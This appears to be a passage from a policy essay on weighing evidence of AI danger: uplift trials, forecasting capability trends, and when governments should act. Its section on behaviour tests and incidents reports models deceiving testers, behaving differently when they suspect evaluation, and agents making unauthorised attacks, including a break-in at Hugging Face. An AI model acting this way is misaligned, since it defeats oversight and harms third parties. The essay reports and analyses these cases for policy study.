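Studies done on computers have found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems that required no laboratory work. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The 4.16 figure is not directly comparable with Active Site's 1.42, which measures finished laboratory work rather than correct answers. Still, someone who had seen only the computer study would probably have expected a larger effect in the laboratory trial.

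Britain's AISI reached a more worrying conclusion than Active Site. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that models make a non-expert almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. It also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This does not by itself show that AI helped them, since more than half of Active Site's internet-only group grew cells. Nobody appears to have published a randomized laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

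Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, no more than some question sets cost, but it took four people more than a year. Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after participants started using the first models and six months after they got access to the newest one, Claude Opus 4.1. If capability doubled every four months, the best models were about four times as capable when the results came out as when the trial began. At that rate, a government that waited for such a trial would have to set its trigger at a quarter of the danger level, even if its protection took no time to build.

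METR's account, written by a researcher who helped run the trial, proposes running a new trial about every six months to check whether the quick tests are still a good guide. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so including another model adds little to it. The proposal suits models whose developer can tighten the safeguards after release, but not those whose weights anyone can download.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), based on an earlier pilot, suggests describing how AI changes what people do instead of seeking statistical proof. Such studies could be smaller and faster. They could show where novices get stuck, as the analysis of Active Site's notebooks did, but they would not settle whether the overall effect is large.

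### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic (2026) says its biology test results leave it in a "zone of ambiguity." Its models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing them is not a strong argument that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

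Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its safety policy, describes the same problem as a "grey zone". In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect that a company would cross a single line both early enough to prevent serious risk and with enough evidence to win support for action around the world.

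In the Bayes example's terms, models no longer fail the easy test, and the hard test's results are about last year's models. Anthropic could act on its doubts by protecting its own products, but those doubts were a weak case for asking other companies or governments to do the same.

### Tests of model behaviour

A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do. Testers might use a honeypot, which gives the model a chance to break a rule when nobody appears to be watching. A violation shows that the model will break the rule in at least some conditions. In September 2026, for example, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

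How often a model misbehaves can depend heavily on the wording of the test. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that, in a test of whether GPT-5 would falsify a log, the rate of deception rose from 3.4% to 21% when the instructions told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. The test shows that GPT-5 can behave deceptively, but neither figure measures how often it would do so in ordinary use.

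Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that this only requires a model to behave differently when its situation looks like a test, not to be aware in any philosophical sense. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences.

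The simplest way to measure awareness is to count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. *The Evaluation Differential* reports a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one evaluation. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports 19% for hazardous tasks with a single exchange and 6% for those in which the model controlled the robot continuously. These rates come from different models and tests, so they do not show a trend.

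A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that researchers examining the model's internal activity found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. So a fall in mentions does not necessarily mean that models recognise tests less often. The news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced such suspicions in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware, or its awareness might just be harder to see.

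The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This is only a correlation. In one episode, a model reasoned that the right answer in the test might be to refuse, then went ahead anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers added or removed thoughts about being tested. This changed how often models acted covertly in one experiment, but had little effect on open-weight models' answers in another.

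Training can make models better at recognising tests. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, when OpenAI and Apollo trained models not to scheme, the models acted covertly less often but also became better at recognising their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models spotting the test. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* cites a finding that Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned tests more often as its training went on. By the end, it mentioned them about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained differently, so the effect is probably not specific to one training method.

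Some testers have started to withhold judgement when a model seems to recognise that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined for this reason to assess a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to explain that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable. These tests are fairly quick to run, but officials may learn little from a clean result about how the model will behave after release.

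### Reports of real incidents

An incident in which a model helped someone cause harm, or caused it without being told to, shows that such harm is possible and avoids doubts about whether a test is realistic. However, a single incident does not show how common the harm is, and people may still disagree about whether it would have happened without the model.

A lack of incidents is much weaker evidence, especially about rare and severe harms. Suppose officials see a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would have a 1% chance each month of causing a catastrophe. It would then have an 89% chance of getting through a year without causing one, so after such a year the officials should lower their estimate only from 20% to 18%.

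The lag starts when the harm occurs, and it can be long even for the company responsible. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

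Incidents that testers contain provide evidence with much less harm than uncontained ones. UK AISI has published a report on unauthorised behaviour by an agent during one of its routine security tests. Such reports can help testers design better honeypots, but a test based on a known incident mainly shows whether a new model would do the same thing.

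## Forecasting when the danger level will be reached

Tests, trials and incident reports describe models that already exist. A government planning protections also needs to know when a later model will reach the danger level. It can extend the trend in past test results or ask people to forecast the date. Both methods have produced large errors about AI, with some forecasts too late and others too early.

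### Extending a trend

To forecast from a trend, testers plot the time horizon of each record-setting model against its release date, on a scale where every doubling has the same height. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. The forecast is the date when the extended line reaches the danger level.

The range around that date comes partly from uncertainty about the newest model. METR estimates this uncertainty by drawing many random samples from its tasks and test runs and recalculating the result for each. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 320 minutes at a 50% success rate, with a range of 170 to 729 minutes.

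Suppose the danger level is a time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week. The table uses METR's doubling times for three periods to forecast when AI models will reach that level. The ranges are too narrow because they include only the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.5.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Months from Claude Opus 4.5 to 40 hours | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 | 11 to 25 |
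| Since 2023 | 131 days | 12 | 7 to 16 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 8 | 5 to 11 |

The choice of period shifts the central date by ten months. A government that needs twelve months to build a protection would finish comfortably on time if the top row is right, but months late if the bottom row is right.

Forecasters who fit a trend to a long period can include more models, but they have to assume that the rate of progress stayed constant. With a shorter period, they can detect a change sooner but may mistake a few unusual models for a trend. METR had only six data points when it first suggested that progress had sped up in 2024, according to the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons Now 10x/Year*. Later models supported the suggestion.

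The post nevertheless predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a large share of AI companies' computing budgets. A company can multiply a small budget several times over in a year, but it can't keep doing so for long once the budget is large. If this prediction is right, dates based on the 89-day figure are too early.

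The choice of tasks also affects the forecast. In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, which cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 without any model improving. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new set better and thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

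### How an estimate for cyberattacks changed in six months

Britain's AISI measures how long a cybersecurity task a model can complete by testing whether it can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. A government three doublings from a danger level would have expected to reach it in 24 months under the November estimate and in about 14 under the February one.

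AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and each performed well above both trends. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, leaves open whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI checked that its February estimate did not depend on any one model by leaving out each model in turn, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range describes only how well the line fits past models, and the next two models did not fall on it. AISI warns that the curve is not a prediction.

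A fast trend had some independent support. AISI calculated that METR's results for software tasks implied a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The slowdown predicted in the LessWrong post had not appeared, at least up to that model.

AISI's figures also understate what the models can do. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over time. In its larger exercises, where a model attacks a simulated company network, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. An attacker with a big budget could therefore reach a given level before the trend line does.

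Capabilities can also improve without the release of a new model. A later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, succeeding in three out of ten attempts at one that no model had solved before. However, the simulated networks were small and undefended, and AISI says it cannot tell from this evidence how well the same abilities would work against defended systems.

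### What happens when the hard tasks run out

To estimate a time horizon, testers need tasks that the model fails. They fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, then read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. If the model passes nearly every task, the curve doesn't fall far enough to show where it would cross.

AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and also the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, AISI could not calculate time horizons for such models.

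METR had the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. One of METR's researchers called the measurement "extremely noisy". The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, which is 15 months of progress if capability doubles every four months. The range also includes the invented danger level of 40 hours, so a government could not know from METR's test whether the model had already reached that level or was still a year short of it.

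Including more long tasks can narrow the uncertainty in these estimates. When METR raised its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing a person on a month-long task delays the result by a month, and models may have improved by then.

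Another option is to require a higher success rate. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that Mythos Preview exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% success level, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. He is right that a model that fails half the time may be of limited use. However, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. A higher threshold would not have helped AISI much either, because Mythos Preview never failed AISI's longest tasks.

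Marcus also points out that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend on a broader index of AI capability. A jump on one test may be specific to the skill it measures. A jump in hacking skill alone would still matter to a government worried about cyberattacks.

Some critics doubt that we can learn much about real work from such trends. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or AI agents, and rarely penalize mistakes. He also thinks that METR timed too few people and that the sample was biased. METR acknowledges that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

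How much this changes a forecast depends on whether the gap between tests and real work is stable. If the longest real tasks models can manage are one eighth as long as the longest test tasks, their ability at real work is three doublings behind. That is a delay of a year if task length doubles every four months. If the gap is growing, the delay will grow too. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap is growing, based on data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Such data partly reflect which jobs staff choose to hand over, so they may understate what the models could do.

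### Asking forecasters

Organisers of forecasting studies usually ask each person for several dates, such as the years by which they think an event has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of happening. The organisers then report the median answer to each question. Many studies compare specialists with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, often from tournaments on world politics.

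In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of biological weapons. It asked when an AI model would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing failed experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched such a team by April 2025.

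The participants therefore predicted the capability at least five years too late. A government that had relied on their median would have planned to finish its protections long after the capability arrived.

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four measures of AI progress, three of them standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to what actually happened, and experts 24.6%. The fourth measure was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters had put the chance of that by July 2025 at 2.3%.

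The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Because the forecasters were not too cautious about technology in general, applying the same correction to all their forecasts would not fix their AI dates.

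Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the rule either. This supports starting a forecast from the current trend, though less strongly than it seems to, because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A planner who asks each expert for a single date and uses the spread of those dates as the range would miss about half the variation.

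The panel has continued to underestimate progress on some measures. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on a test of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commenting on the article cautioned that the test had 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

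The panel's survey of April and May 2026 asked about METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate. The longest was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports median forecasts for when the horizon would reach eight hours: 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Starting from 1.5 hours, even a doubling time of seven months would reach eight hours by autumn 2027. Either the experts expected a marked slowdown or they had not worked out what the trend implied.

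Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median expert thought arrival before 2100 was 80% likely. Combining these medians gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and even odds by the later 2050s. The forecasts also used a demanding definition of AGI, which required the AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. A model could reach the danger level for a particular harm long before it met that standard.

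The wording of a question can also mislead. This one asked whether most panellists would agree that AGI existed, so answering it meant forecasting opinion as well as technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrected its account of an earlier question that asked people to predict the panel's judgement.

### Forecasts that came too early

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI progress month by month up to superintelligence at the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their estimate to about 75%.

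At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event expected 21 months after publication would take 32 months. At 75%, it would take 28. An error that large could make a government rush or damage the forecasters' credibility, but the direction of the forecast was right.

The average combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

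The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. METR's results were on pace with the central version of the group's model, but ran at only 66% of the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error. The overall figure also depends on the weighting. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% even in February, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse measure. They were grading their own work, and they published the predictions and outcomes so that others could check them.

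According to *A Visualization of Changing AGI Timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo also moved their own dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Such reversals are reasonable when new evidence points in different directions, but they are awkward for a planner who has tied a budget to one date, because a project cancelled after the first revision would have to restart after the second.

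Forecasters can overestimate a capability even a few months ahead, as they did with Active Site's laboratory trial. The median virologist expected 40% of the novices with AI models to complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16%, but only about 5% did. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence that superforecasters are better at such questions. But it shows that virologists can expect too much of AI in the laboratory, even though experts in the same field expected its results on a written virology test years later than they came.

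### Errors about capability and errors about harm

A forecast of harm combines a forecast of capability with a judgement about what people will do with it. For harm in a given year, the calculation is:

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm | capability) + P(no capability) × P(harm | no capability)

A forecaster can be badly wrong about when a capability will arrive and still be right about how likely harm is once it does. In the biological risk survey, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. AI reached that level years earlier than forecast, but its early arrival did not show that the 1.5% estimate was right.

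Nobody will be able to check that figure soon. If the risk were 1.5% every year, there would still be a 50% chance of going 46 years without such an epidemic. Forecasts of capability, by contrast, can be proved wrong within months. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was nearly unrelated to their views on catastrophic risk, so a good record of forecasting AI test results does little to show whose forecasts of harm to believe.

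Some evidence suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates of harm when the capability arrived. The institute conducted its later survey about the Active Site trial after o3 had matched the virologists, yet the median forecaster still put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and defined an outbreak differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. People may find a hypothetical test result more alarming than a real one, or the forecasters may have decided that the test was a poor guide to the danger.

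Evidence about capability is also only a partial guide to harm. When forecasters learned how badly novices had done in the trial, their median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 who answered again did not change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked them to suppose that a repeat with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%, so a hypothetical fivefold effect in the laboratory roughly doubled their original estimate.

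*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* explicitly estimates the harm that could follow from a capability, using historical cases and expert judgement. It considers a scenario in which AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also does well in a study of how an attack would be carried out. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, or about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The estimate is highly uncertain, but a planner can see which assumption to question.

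### Making a forecast that planners can use

A forecast for planning should give a range that includes the early date planners need to set their deadline, such as the date by which there is a 10% chance of reaching the danger level. In the 40-hour example, all three fitted periods are defensible, so the range should run from 5 months to at least 25 months. A forecaster who expects progress to depart from the trend should say why and by how much. Forecasters should estimate capability and harm separately, since new evidence may change only one of the estimates.

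Forecasters should also say in advance what evidence would change their forecasts. Before the results of the Active Site trial came out, the institute asked its participants how different results would affect their estimates of outbreak risk. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a similar pilot, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted AI's effects on society under several hypothetical test results. A government could decide in advance to switch to the doubling time since 2024 if the next two record-setting models score above the trend line fitted to models released since 2023. Officials would then find it harder to dismiss each surprise as a fluke.

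Forecasts need regular updates because they can go out of date quickly. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell by 40% in three months. The AI Futures Project intends to update its forecasts regularly, but other work delayed its second-quarter update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), until August. A schedule therefore needs staff whose job is to keep to it, and a rule for updating early when a model exceeds the forecast.

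It also helps to survey the same people again, because otherwise a shift in the median date may reflect a change in who answered. Nine months after asking about AI's impact by 2040, the institute repeated the question and compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had taken part both times. Most had barely changed their answers, but on average both groups expected a larger impact than before.

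## Deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to act

How strong the evidence must be depends on the action. A 10% chance of serious harm may be ample reason to make companies report accidents but far too little to justify closing an industry. A government can also delay the decision while it looks for better evidence, but delay is risky if the harm may be near.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple rule for people who must decide whether to pay for protection against bad weather, such as a fruit grower who can heat an orchard on a night that may bring frost. With a term added for protection that only partly works, the rule is to act if:

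p × e × L > C

Here *p* is the probability of the harm if nobody acts, *L* is the loss it would cause, *e* is the share of that loss the protection would prevent, and *C* is what the protection costs. If a protection costs $2 billion and would prevent half of a $100 billion loss, it is worth buying when *p* is above 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%.

The same evidence can therefore be strong enough for one measure and too weak for another. The table uses invented figures and assumes a possible loss of $100 billion throughout.

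| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Probability of harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make companies report incidents | $0.1 billion | 10% | 1% |
| Build the protection | $2 billion | 50% | 4% |
| Halt development | $40 billion | 80% | 50% |

An official who wants to build the protection does not have to show that the harm is likely. Anthropic's biology tests left the company in a "zone of ambiguity" that could easily include probabilities of harm above 4%. Someone can also oppose a halt and still accept that there is a danger.

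Most arguments are about *p*, the probability of the harm, but *e*, the share of the loss that the protection would prevent, matters just as much. If the protection would prevent only a tenth of the loss, the probability needed to justify acting rises from 4% to 20%. If the protection is certain to be finished after the harm occurs, no probability is high enough to justify it.

The rule treats a 4% chance of losing $100 billion as equivalent to losing $4 billion for certain. Many people would pay more than that to avoid a catastrophe they could not recover from, so their threshold for acting is lower. The rule also leaves out who pays and who benefits, which is often what the political argument is about.

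### When it pays to wait

Suppose the $2 billion protection takes twelve months to build. If the government starts today, the public has protection from month 12. If it first spends six months studying the risk, the public has protection from month 18. There is a 10% chance that the harm comes at some point after month 12. (Harm before then would find the public unprotected either way.)

Suppose also that the study has a 60% chance of correctly showing that the government doesn't need to build the protection. Waiting then saves 60% of $2 billion, or $1.2 billion on average, but leaves the public unprotected between months 12 and 18. If the harm has a 2% chance of arriving in that gap, the lack of protection costs an average of 2% × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $1 billion, so waiting is slightly better. If the chance is 4%, that cost rises to $2 billion, and waiting is clearly worse. The two choices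 are equal at 2.4%.

The overall chance of harm is 10% in both cases, and only the timing differs. News that a danger is coming sooner can therefore reverse the decision even if the danger is no more likely. The table gives the average total cost of each choice, including both the protection and the harm.

| Choice | 2% chance of harm in the gap | 4% chance of harm in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $10 billion | $10 billion |
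| Build the protection, starting today | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Study first, then build unless the study clears the risk | $6.8 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Start building today, and stop if the study clears the risk | $6.1 billion | $6.1 billion |

The last row assumes that the first six months of building cost $0.5 billion and the rest costs $1.5 billion. The government then has a 60% chance of saving the $1.5 billion without any delay. This beats waiting even when the danger is slow, so officials asked to choose between acting and studying should first check whether they can do both.

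The small advantage of waiting at 2% depends on generous assumptions:

- The study is free. If it cost more than $0.2 billion, building today would be cheaper.
- The study never clears a real danger. If it wrongly cleared one real danger in ten, that would add nearly $0.4 billion to the cost of waiting. Real studies can do much worse. Active Site's trial would probably have missed a doubling in novices' odds of success.
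- The protection costs the same in six months as it does today. A government that later has to hurry will probably pay more.
- The government really does the study. If it waits without paying for research, it gets the delay and learns little.

Evidence that a danger will arrive sooner can weaken the case for building a protection at once. If most of the risk moves to before month 12, a protection that takes twelve months to build is worth less. If the chance of harm after month 12 fell from 10% to 3%, the protection would no longer be worth building, because 3% is below the 4% threshold. The government would then need a quicker protection or a way to slow the technology down.

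### Choices that nobody can undo

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that irreversible decisions deserve special caution when better information may arrive later. They were considering the development of wild land. A society that leaves a valley alone can still build there later, but once it builds, it cannot get the valley back. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value.

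A developer may do better to delay publishing a model's weights even when publishing now would do more good than harm on average. Suppose there is an 80% chance that publication would do $10 billion of good and a 20% chance that it would do $30 billion of harm. Publishing now is then worth $2 billion on average. Suppose also that the developer will know in six months which case is true, and that the delay would reduce the good by $1 billion. A developer that waits has an 80% chance of doing $9 billion of good and otherwise doesn't publish. Waiting is therefore worth $7.2 billion on average, $5.2 billion more than publishing now.

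The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). He showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. The developer who looks only at the $2 billion makes this mistake.

The irreversibility of a catastrophe seems to favour early protection, but spending on protection can be irreversible too. In his 1996 work on greenhouse gases, the American economist Charles Kolstad pointed out that money spent on pollution controls is hard to recover if the danger turns out to be small. The prospect of learning more is then a reason to spend less now. In his climate model, this effect was stronger than the opposing effect of being unable to take emissions back.

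In the earlier example, waiting saved $1.2 billion because the government could recover none of the $2 billion. If it could resell the equipment for half the price, waiting would save only $0.6 billion, and building today would be better even with a 2% chance of harm in the gap. This supports Collingridge's advice to prefer measures that are easy to undo, such as those with resale value or an expiry date.

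*Radical Optionality* applies similar reasoning to AI governance. It assumes that there is a real possibility that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it, and that governments will have to oversee it in some way. On these assumptions, it makes sense to build the capacity to govern AI before choosing the rules. The argument is weaker for anyone who doubts that such AI could arrive so soon, although staff who can evaluate AI systems would be useful even if progress were slow.

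### Whether to give extra weight to an early danger

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that when a danger might come soon or much later, planners should often favour the early case, even if it is less likely. More people will probably work on a risk as it becomes more obvious, and each extra person adds less than the one before. If the danger comes early, few others will have prepared, so an extra person's work counts for more.

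Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of arriving in three years and an 80% chance of arriving in fifteen. Ten teams will have worked on it by the early date and a hundred by the late one. If an extra team's value is inversely proportional to the number of teams, preparing for the early date has an expected value of 0.2/10, or 0.02, compared with 0.8/100, or 0.008, for the late one. An extra team would therefore do more good by preparing for the early date, even though it is only a quarter as likely.

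The conclusion depends on how much the team can do in three years. If it would be less than 40% as productive in that time, the late case is the better choice. Some protections also do nothing until they are complete. If a protection needs fifty teams and only ten will exist by the early date, adding an eleventh makes no difference. The argument therefore works best for protections that people can build quickly and that help even when half finished, such as stricter access controls or emergency plans.

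It also works better for a small charity than for a large government. The charity can take everyone else's effort as given and look for gaps. A government that will employ ninety of the hundred future teams could hire some of them earlier.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same institute, considered when to do such work in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He noted that people who work long before a danger arrives are "nearsighted", since they cannot see its details and may solve the wrong problem. This is a reason to leave detailed technical work until later. But he thought early effort was especially valuable for changing the direction of a field, improving one's own abilities and attracting more people. Ord had decades in mind. If the danger is only two or three years away, a larger field has less time to produce results, and the details are easier to see.

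Giving more weight in a plan to the case where the danger comes early should not make anyone think that case is more likely. A planner who reports the early date as the forecast because it is the one worth preparing for will usually look wrong, and may not be believed when the danger does come early.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024 California was debating SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to write and follow safety commitments. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues responded in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) by asking that "highly committal" policies meet a high standard of evidence. They feared that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as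 search engines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a few days later, arguing in part that regulation should rest on empirical evidence.

Transformer objected at the time that the best evidence of an AI catastrophe would be the catastrophe itself, which everyone wants to avoid. It warned that if legislators wait until a model shows a dangerous capability and then take another 24 months to pass a law, the law may come too late. If capability doubles every four months, the best models would be 64 times as capable by then.

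Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise a different objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, since the documents could be used against them in court. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many have worked for or taken money from the companies involved.

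Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, much as a food rule might ban an ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, much as a food rule might require nutrition labels. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce information. Casper and colleagues list fifteen process rules, including registering frontier models, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they counted nine of the fifteen in the European Union but only one in Britain and one in the United States, in both cases a government institute for AI.

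They are right that a low cost justifies acting on weak evidence, as the cost-loss rule implies. Process rules may also increase the chance that a study will settle the question. But they go too far in treating the downside of registration as practically negligible. Fifteen sets of paperwork might be a small burden for OpenAI but a serious one for a start-up. The reports are also useful only if someone in government has the skill to read them.

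The paper also compares calls for more evidence on AI with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen people who wrote the evidence-based policy statement had business ties that the statement did not disclose. This is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it doesn't show that the statement's argument is wrong. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because the industry was disputing strong evidence of harm that had already happened, whereas much of the evidence about catastrophic AI risks does not exist yet.

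The two groups are fairly close on what to do next. Bommasani and colleagues want early-warning systems as soon as possible, to give society more time to respond, and suggest a registry of capable models might help. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules. The two groups mainly disagree about whether governments should use the law now to collect evidence, and about how much weight to give harms that nobody has yet observed.

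### Acting on probabilities that nobody can check

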